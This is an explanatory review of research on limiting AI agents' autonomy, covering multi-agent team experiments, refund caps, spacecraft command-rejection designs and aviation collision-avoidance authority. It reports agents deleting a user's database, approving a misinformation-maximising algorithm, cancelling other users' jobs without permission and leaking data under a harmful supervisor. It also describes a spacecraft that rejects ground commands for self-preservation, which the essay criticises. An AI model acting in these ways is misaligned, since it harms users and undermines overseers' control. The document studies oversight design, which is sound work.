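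The estimates should be made for each kind of task rather than for an agent as a whole. The agent that erased Jason Lemkin's database had no special knowledge that justified the deletion, the loss could have been permanent, and answering a request for approval would have taken Lemkin a few seconds. These facts all favour limiting the agent's discretion to delete data. An autonomous delivery van routing around a traffic jam has more information than its dispatcher and can turn back if it is wrong, so the dispatcher should let it choose the route.

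The condition can also show where to set a cap. Suppose an agent handles refund requests, and 5% of the refunds it grants are unjustified. An employee can check a refund for $2 and catches 80% of the unjustified ones, but also refuses 5% of the justified ones, each of which costs the company $10 in goodwill. For a refund of *L* dollars, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × *L*, or 0.04 × *L*. It costs an average of 2 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10, or about $2.48. Checking is therefore worthwhile only for refunds above about $62, and the agent should decide on smaller ones alone.

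An agent that tries to please customers might get around this cap by splitting a $100 refund into two of $50. The company should therefore apply the limit to each customer's total and check a random sample of the smaller refunds to see whether the error rate is still 5%.

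## Do limits make teams of AI agents safer, and what do they cost?

Developers increasingly have language-model agents work in teams, in which a manager agent divides a job among several others. Roles restrict what each agent works on, and reviewers check the results. In experiments published in 2026, teams were still often less safe than one agent, partly because each member kept to its own part of the job. Restrictions helped when one agent had both the duty and the power to keep the whole system safe, or when the restrictions targeted the specific mistake agents were making. Their effect on the quality and price of the work seems to depend largely on whether the agent in charge can check what it is judging.

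### Better for the client, worse for everyone else

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on cases in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market presence and profit margins. This job was modelled on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending and paid a large settlement. The agents in a consulting team emailed each other ideas, and one of them wrote the proposal.

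The other two jobs were to write software. One program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other recommended news articles from a collection that included false ones. In both jobs, safer programs did worse on the business goal.

A language model graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For the software, the ethics score depended on how many sepsis cases or false articles the program got wrong. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

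| Job | Business score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Part of the ethics gap between teams and single agents in consulting came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score. A single agent sometimes declined a dubious job, but if only some members of a team declined, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. About 78% of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues left out refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' work less ethical, giving teams an average score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Their agreement reflects ordinary moral judgement more than expertise.

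The transcripts suggest two causes. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. An agent that had to produce only a financial projection did not ask whether the plan would hurt anyone, whereas a single agent working on the whole plan always considered its ethics. Second, agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them. Review didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

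Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consulting teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. It depended more on the model, and with Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini was poor at following the instructions for working in a team. The study therefore shows that a single agent's good behaviour may not carry over to a team, but not that it usually fails to.

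### Eight coders and a sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined the sepsis task more closely. Its basic team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The team received 400 patient records, about a quarter of them from patients with sepsis, and had to write a program to decide whether to treat or discharge each new patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal.

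The agents had two goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and it should cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Srinivasan and colleagues chose these numbers so that no program could achieve both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. To catch 95% of them, a program has to treat at least 27 people, which costs $1,445 per patient even if it never treats anyone unnecessarily:

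(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 people, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had information about both goals and had to choose which one to sacrifice.

The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the basic team scored 59 points lower than a single agent, which means that the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

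The three models with large gaps were also the most capable, but this pattern did not hold for the news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's result in a team on one task applies to another task.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The manager split the sepsis program into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message each other. Each coder could complete its module exactly as instructed, and the finished program could still discharge most of the patients who had sepsis. The only way to discover this was to run the whole program on patient records, which no coder was assigned to do.

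People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it too, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to an emergency. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for something similar in their agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Agents that noticed harm did not always act. Some wrote that another agent should fix the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others carried on without comment.

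Teams tested their programs, noticed faults and fixed them less often than single agents did. Averaged over the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the basic team. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. This doesn't prove that they caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. The explanation is still convincing, because a fault is unlikely to be fixed if nobody has looked for it.

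The coders' restraint was reasonable in itself. Developers train models to follow a specification closely, and a coder that rewrites other agents' modules whenever it disagrees with them could do a lot of damage. Designers use roles partly to prevent such interference. But roles also leave each agent concerned with only its own part of the job, and safety was a property of the whole program. Restricting each agent was harmless only if somebody else was responsible for checking the whole program.

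### Which changes closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat to the team and tested three forms of peer review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everyone. In another version, they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. No form of review reliably closed the gap. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager.

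Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change any file in it. In the other, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the basic team.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
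| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | +54 | +16 | −3 | 0 | +6 |
| Safety document | +54 | +16 | +7 | +5 | +11 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 | +16 | −1 |
| Document and lead | +84 | +29 | +36 | +19 | +11 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +59 | +36 | +35 | +1 | +5 |

Teams reliably came within the range of single agents only when they had both the document and a lead. Some of those single agents had also been told that they were responsible for safety. The pattern was similar in the worst tenth of runs. The lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested their program and fixed its faults more often, which accounts for about three quarters of the lead's benefit. The document did not make testing more common, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own module.

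The gain in safety cost money, because a program that catches more cases usually treats more people. One that treated everybody would have a perfect safety score and cost $4,000 per patient. A team may therefore score higher than a single agent just by spending more, without making a better decision. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on the value of catching a case, as it does for any limit on an agent's discretion.

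The document and lead also helped with the news recommender, though less consistently. They brought four models to within a few points of a single agent, while Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility accounts for only about 16% of the gap on this task, and even that could be due to chance. Agents in the basic team noticed harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and a safety lead is less useful if it doesn't recognize the harm it should prevent. Harm may be harder to notice in the recommender because a popular false article may look like a success, whereas a missed sepsis case shows up as an obvious error when somebody runs the program on labelled records.

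On the ten consulting jobs, Srinivasan and colleagues appointed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. For most of the other models, the gap between team and single agent was smaller to begin with. All the models were Anthropic's, so it is unknown whether an ethics lead would work as well with other companies' models.

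### One agent for everybody or one each

The agents in these teams shared a goal. When each agent works for a different person, the agents also have to decide whose wishes come first. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models, and the users always competed for something, such as computing time or appointments at a fully booked clinic.

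The coordinator did better in every setting. The table shows three of them for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
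| Urgent patients at a full clinic | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. Some requests affected safety, such as needing to eat early because of a medication schedule.

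The researchers' agents had to decide which jobs to drop, and many of the agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so judging agents only by the group's output would have rewarded them for overriding people they did not work for.

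Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the code-merging setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the official order of priority. They had lacked an agreed ranking, and an agent with authority was one way to provide it.

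Having a lead agent did not help with ordering group meals. Users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placed it before the request had entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with different restrictions. With Opus 5, simply trying again succeeded 46% of the time, and allowing only a lead to place orders succeeded 47% of the time. When the software blocked every order until the agent had read its messages, the success rate rose to 73%. This narrow form of regimentation worked because it addressed the cause of the failures.

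At the clinic, agents tended to avoid displacing routine appointments. Those running on Opus 5 often booked urgent patients for a later day, and those on Sonnet 5 often offered a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to give urgent patients an appointment that day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's rate without these instructions. When the Opus 5 agents already shared patients' notes, letting them also message each other lowered their success rate from 81% to 70%.

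Most of these outcomes concern service more than safety, although an urgent patient who waits too long may be harmed. The right restriction seems to depend on why a team fails. Appointing a manager, for example, would not have helped with the group meals.

### When the supervisor is the problem

A supervisor who uses their authority over an agent badly can make things worse. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Workerville* with 210 simulated office tasks and six models from different companies. In each task, one agent had tools and a memory of earlier work, a simulated user supervised it, and other agents sent it messages. Luo and colleagues made the supervisor, the other agents and the memory supportive, neutral or harmful, and ran every task in 16 combinations.

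A harmful supervisor pressed the agent to act before getting approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. Harmful colleagues presented shortcuts as efficient. A harmful memory contained resentment towards the user or earlier cases in which the agent had acted before asking. Language-model judges counted a run as unsafe if the agent leaked information, did something destructive or neglected its assigned work. The researchers had compared these judges with human ones.

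In neutral surroundings, 27% of runs were unsafe. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a harmful one increased the rate of unsafe runs by 43 percentage points. The same change in colleagues increased it by 40 points, and in memory by 34. Each change increased the rate in all six models.

Adding supportive colleagues to a team with a harmful supervisor lowered the unsafe rate by only 6 points on average, and in only three of the six models. Combining a supportive supervisor and supportive colleagues with a harmful memory increased the rate by 14.5 points over the harmful memory alone, in all six models. Luo et al. have no explanation for this increase. The effects of harmful influences also did not simply add up. Agents leaked information in 17% of runs with no harmful influence, 60% with two and 50% with all three. Luo et al. suggest that a third influence may add little new pressure or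 may conflict with the others, but they did not test this.

The harmful supervisor often asked directly for the unsafe action, so the study partly measures whether agents obey bad orders from someone entitled to give them. That still matters to designers. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead worked well with authority over the whole program, but a lead with bad instructions would have the same authority. An organization that lets one agent direct others should therefore also limit what that agent can order, for example by denying everyone in the team access to restricted files.

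### Long rulebooks and short reminders

Many teams limit their agents with written procedures, which take up part of a model's context. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) placed a roughly 5,200-character operating procedure before an agent's task. The procedure described how to plan and check work and listed nine kinds of decisions the agent should not make alone. They tested it on 75 simulated healthcare administration tasks, using models of very different strengths.

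The procedure sometimes helped strong models. In 25 tasks about obtaining an insurer's approval before a treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 with the procedure and 6 without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 8 with it and 3 without it, and GPT-5.6-sol solved 7 either way. But on tasks that involved reviewing requests for approval on the insurer's behalf, Gemini's average score fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used the procedure.

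A weaker model, Qwen3.6, solved 2 of 20 tasks without the procedure and 1 with it. When Johnson and Naimi instead added a single sentence telling the model to check that every change had been saved, it solved 4. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but a shortened version of the procedure did less harm than the full one, which suggests that the procedure's length was part of the problem.

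The best results on the approval tasks came from giving Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case required, based on the insurer's policy and published standards. It then solved 17 of the 25 tasks on the first attempt. A specific rule was more useful than a general one, as with the clinic's booking instructions.

Johnson and Naimi tested individual agents and measured whether they completed their tasks, but not whether they caused harm. They did not test human approval or rules enforced by software, which are also part of their framework. The results therefore provide little evidence about governance as a whole, but they show that written rules can reduce an agent's performance, especially when the model is weak.

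### Does central control improve the work?

Experiments on performance seem to contradict each other. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found that agents did best when they chose their own roles. She ran more than 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight models. The tasks ranged from reviewing software security to resolving a conflict between a company's executives, and another language model graded the answers.

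She compared four main ways of coordinating a team:

- **Central control.** One agent analyses the task and gives every other agent a role, and they all work at the same time.
- **Fixed order.** Agents take turns. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or decides not to take part.
- **Announcements.** All the agents announce which roles they intend to take, then make their final choices together.
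- **Full autonomy.** All the agents choose at once, knowing only which roles they took in earlier tasks.

In a pilot study with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, fixed order scored an average of 0.724 out of 1 for quality, central control 0.640, announcements 0.510 and full autonomy 0.503. Fixed order scored 44% higher than full autonomy, under which agents often duplicated each other's roles. In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed order scored 0.875 and central control 0.767, a difference of 14%. The difference was about 12% with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

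Dochkina concludes that agents need a little structure and a lot of freedom. But under fixed order, unlike central control, agents both choose their own roles and see each other's finished work. Seeing finished work might explain the whole advantage of fixed order. A fairer comparison would use a manager that assigned roles one at a time, after reading what the team had done so far. Fixed order is also slow, because the last of 16 agents has to wait for the other 15.

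She also reports that freedom hurts weaker models, based on a small comparison of teams that chose their roles freely with teams that had fixed roles. Freedom improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and reduced GLM-5's by 9.6%. But GLM-5 also did better when it chose its own roles in a fixed order than under central control, and the 44% advantage came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. It is plausible that weaker models need more guidance, but this study provides little evidence for it.

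### A team organized like a company

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *OrgAgent*, where a hierarchy usually did better than a flat team. In the hierarchy, which resembled a company, three executive agents planned the work and decided how many workers it needed. One worker drafted an answer, and others could review or improve it. Two final agents settled the answer and checked its format. In the flat team, agents with the same job titles discussed the question as equals for up to three rounds.

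The researchers tested both teams with three models on three sets of reading and reasoning questions. The hierarchy did better in seven of the nine combinations. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it scored 63 out of 100 on a reading test, compared with 31 for the flat team. But on puzzles about long stories, the hierarchy scored 60 with the same model, and the flat team scored 69.

The hierarchies succeeded on the reading test partly because they were more likely to say so when the text didn't answer a question. In their standard configuration, they did this for 19% to 37% of unanswerable questions, while the flat teams did it for at most 3%. This is a modest sign that layers of checking can make agents more careful, although the hierarchies still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

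The hierarchy was also cheaper than the flat team, using 46% to 79% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text by which companies usually charge for language models). It scored higher than a single agent in all nine combinations, but used roughly 4 to 22 times as many tokens.

### Why the results differ

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) provides the cleanest test because it changed only the manager's authority and kept the roles, models, tools and data the same. Five agents, including a researcher, a writer, a critic and a manager, wrote a market report on each of 43 laptops, once with a manager that could only comment and once with a manager that could send work back for revision up to twice.

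The team whose manager could only comment wrote slightly more useful reports, according to a panel of language models, which gave them an average score of 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for the other team's. The team whose manager had more authority used 52% more tokens. Its writer's first drafts were no different from the other team's reports, and the gap in usefulness appeared only in revision. Writers who had to revise kept most of their text and added qualifications such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager never used its extra authority, the reports were no worse than the other team's.

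The loss of quality is uncertain, though the extra expense is much clearer. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the flat team's only 54% of the time and often disagreed with each other.

The three studies used words such as "hierarchy" and "flat" for quite different arrangements.

| Study | Power of the agents in charge | The freer team | Tasks | Which did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
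| Dochkina | Assign every role before work starts | Takes turns, sees finished work and chooses roles | Open-ended business and technical problems | Freer team |
| Wang and colleagues | Plan the work, choose workers and check answers in stages | Discusses as equals for several rounds | Questions with short answers | Hierarchy, in seven of nine cases |
| Agachan and colleagues | Send work back | Works in sequence, with comments from the manager | Market reports | Freer team, slightly |

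This explains the contradictory findings about cost. Wang and colleagues' flat team was expensive because every agent took part in long discussions, and the hierarchy saved tokens by shortening those discussions. Agachan and colleagues' flat team already worked in an efficient sequence, so a manager with more power could only raise the cost.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement about quality. Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work, and hurts when it can only offer an opinion. A reviewer can check a short answer against a passage of text, but can't check the strategic advice in a market report the same way. The laptops' technical specifications could be checked, but both teams got nearly all of them right, so a manager had little to correct.

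How easily a manager can check the work may also explain the safety results. The sepsis team's safety lead could run the program on labelled records and count the missed patients, whereas a reviewer who read a single module could not. The lead was less effective on the news task, where agents seldom noticed the harm. None of these experiments varied ease of checking alone, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

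### From simulated teams to real ones

Simulations are good for comparing arrangements because researchers can run the same task many times and change one feature of the team. Srinivasan and colleagues could therefore show that adding a safety lead caused teams to catch more cases of sepsis in their simulated task. But they designed the task so that safety and cost had to conflict. The result shows how agents choose in such a conflict, not how often real teams will face one. A hospital would also be unlikely to let a team of agents decide how many deaths to accept to meet a budget.

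The results also depend on the models tested. In Shen and colleagues' study, the sepsis gap had nearly vanished with Opus 4.5, but in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, which organized the team differently, it was 35 points with the newer Opus 4.6. Both research groups had ties to Anthropic and worked mostly with its models. The findings of *Worse Together* and *Workerville* are more likely to generalize because models from several companies behaved similarly, although *Worse Together* tested its fixes almost entirely on Claude models.

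A company that wants to use a team should therefore test the team on the task it would do and compare it with a single agent. If the single agent is safer and good enough at the job, the company may not need a team. Otherwise, the company can use the transcripts to find out whether the team failed because nobody checked the work as a whole, because an agent acted before reading its messages, or for some other reason. Such tests can be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

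## When do limits on autonomy make a system less safe?

Narrow task boundaries made some teams of AI agents less safe, because no agent was responsible for checking the finished program. Limits can also make a single agent less safe. Most limits leave the final decision to a supervisor, which can be worse than letting the agent decide if the supervisor is out of reach, reacts too slowly, contradicts another supervisor or gives a harmful order. Some of the best-documented cases come from spaceflight and aviation, where engineers have had decades to work out how much freedom a machine needs.

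### Spacecraft that test their orders

In the early 1990s the European Space Agency developed a plan for spacecraft that could continue a mission after losing contact with the ground. Each would carry a copy of the mission's master schedule, along with software to turn it into detailed commands. Wan, Braspenning and Vreeswijk object in *Limits to Ground Control in Autonomous Spacecraft* that such a spacecraft would still depend on the ground for almost everything. Ground staff would write the whole schedule, and the software could handle only the faults they had expected. Controllers could also bypass the software and command the instruments directly, even when the spacecraft had more information about its own situation.

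Wan and colleagues base their alternative on feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, but it cannot judge the target itself. An agent that could change all its targets would have no standard for choosing new ones, and might choose one that destroyed it. They conclude that an agent in uncertain surroundings needs top-level goals that it cannot change, and that all its other goals should serve these.

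The spacecraft tests every new goal against this core, including goals that it receives from the ground. A goal's value, *E*, depends on how well it serves a top-level goal and how important that top-level goal is. If a command adds a goal, the spacecraft accepts it only if the total value of its goals rises. If a command would replace an existing goal *g* with a new goal *g*′, the condition is:

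*E*(*g*′) > *E*(*g*)

The spacecraft rejects any command that fails the test, so ground control has to cooperate with it rather than command it. Wan and colleagues still consider this human supervision, because people choose the spacecraft's top-level goals.

Ground controllers do make mistakes that such a test could catch. In July 2023 NASA sent its Voyager 2 probe commands that accidentally pointed the antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut off contact. A probe that tested commands against the goal of staying in touch could have rejected them. Voyager 2 had a simpler kind of autonomy, a program that realigns the antenna several times a year. The next realignment was due in October, but controllers got a command through in August.

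Wan and colleagues' test could also block a necessary correction, because it cannot distinguish a bad command from one that corrects a mistake in the agent's top-level goals. In September 2017 NASA deliberately flew its Cassini probe into Saturn. The probe was almost out of fuel, and mission planners did not want it to hit a moon that might harbour life, such as Enceladus, where Cassini had discovered jets of water in 2005, years after its launch. Wan and colleagues make self-preservation the first requirement for an autonomous agent. A spacecraft whose unchangeable goals were to survive and to collect data would have rejected NASA's order, because burning up would end both.

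A safer design would let the spacecraft hold a command that fails the test and report the conflict, but require it to carry out the command if the ground confirms it. At Saturn's distance this would take a few hours, because a radio signal needs more than an hour each way. If waiting is dangerous, the spacecraft can take limited action on its own. Many spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode, in which they switch off non-essential equipment, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. This lets them survive until the next command arrives without giving them the power to reject it.

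### An autopilot that overrules the pilot

A supervisor who is present can still be too slow to prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him, and his instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover. At about the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If the system had needed the pilot's permission, he would probably have died.

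*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits Auto GCAS, the F-16's run-time assurance system, with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. In 2016 the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life (Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. All these figures come from organizations with a stake in the system, and someone has to judge whether a pilot would otherwise have crashed, though there is little room for doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

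Withholding this authority from the machine also left F-16 pilots without automatic recovery for years. Shapiro reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 an Air Force doctor found that the analysis had left out how many hours pilots had flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. His review helped revive the programme. By 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure, but it did not reach the F-16 fleet until 2014.

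Auto GCAS has to satisfy three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or keeps a close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority, although it is the system's purpose, because the system prevents none once pilots switch it off. A pilot in one study that Hobbs and Li cite thought pilots would probably turn it off after a single mistake. Suppose a cautious version prevents 99% of crashes when switched on, but irritates 20% of pilots so much that they turn it off. It then prevents only about 79% of crashes overall (0.99 × 0.8). If a version that waits longer to intervene prevents 95% when switched on, and only 2%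 of pilots turn it off, it prevents about 93% overall.

Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that researchers agree an intervention should be "timely and aggressive". Auto GCAS, for example, pulls the aircraft up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

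A system that can override pilots can also cause a crash. On Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the pilots tried to climb. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. Auto GCAS is safer because it checks its hardware and software before it requests a manoeuvre, uses a manoeuvre that pilots understand, and returns control as soon as the danger has passed. These features are as important as the computer's speed, since a faster computer can also do harm faster when its sensor is faulty.

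Small civilian aircraft now have a system that can take over and land the plane. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland activated automatically after a twin-engine aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots remained conscious and decided to let it land, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real World Emergency Landing After In Flight Crisis*. Autoland could activate without first determining whether the pilots were fit to fly, and the pilots could still decide what to do next.

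### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises the pilots but does not fly the aircraft. Nearby aircraft exchange radio signals, and each device calculates the time until they are closest to each other. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", at about 35 seconds. The two devices coordinate, so that if one crew has to climb, the other has to descend.

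On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The following table uses the timeline in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
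| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is on their right, but it is on their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
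| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot objected that the device was telling them to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew acted within their rules, since their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS. Either rule might have worked if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and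 the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The controller had little chance of correcting the mistake. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, found that he was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The visual conflict warning on his screen was off for maintenance, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him by phone. He also did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received.

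A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision before Überlingen. In January 2001 a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a Japan Air Lines jumbo jet to descend, while its TCAS gave an instruction to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the other aircraft also descended, following its own TCAS. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always comply with TCAS, in a letter sent to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

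### Which authority has priority

ICAO strengthened its rules in 2003. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, contains the current European wording. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as they can, and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. In the meantime, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it away from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre.

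The device has priority only for those few seconds. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that they must obey the controller until they receive a resolution advisory. Some pilots had begun to manoeuvre on their own after seeing traffic on the display, which is not accurate enough for that purpose.

Pilots have good reasons to trust the device in the final seconds. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar is slower to update and less accurate than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The device also issues a resolution advisory only after the controller's normal methods have failed to keep the aircraft apart. But it has no information about the controller's plans for the next ten minutes, so it would manage ordinary traffic poorly.

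The rule has not made pilots comply reliably. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from a year of flights over central Europe to assess advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Eight seconds in, pilots were following only 38% of them correctly and had flown in the opposite direction in about a third. Pilots correctly followed 55% of the advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds.

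These results are less alarming than they look. Radar data arrive a few seconds late, and two thirds of all advisories were instructions to level off, often when the controller was already keeping the aircraft properly apart. The study could not determine whether wrong responses had reduced safety. The results are still a reason to let a machine carry out urgent instructions as well as give them. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow advisories and another that prevents unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace.

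Software agents can also receive conflicting instructions, as when a user tells an agent to continue and an automated monitor tells it to stop. This conflict is usually easier to resolve because stopping does little harm in most tasks, so the instruction to stop can take priority. Two aircraft on a collision course have no such safe default. When stopping is dangerous, designers need a more detailed rule that states when one authority takes over from another and when it gives control back. Every agent involved has to follow the same rule. BFU also urged ICAO to develop a way to send resolution advisories to controllers automatically, which implies that a supervisor needs to know when the rule has taken effect.

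### Robots that refuse

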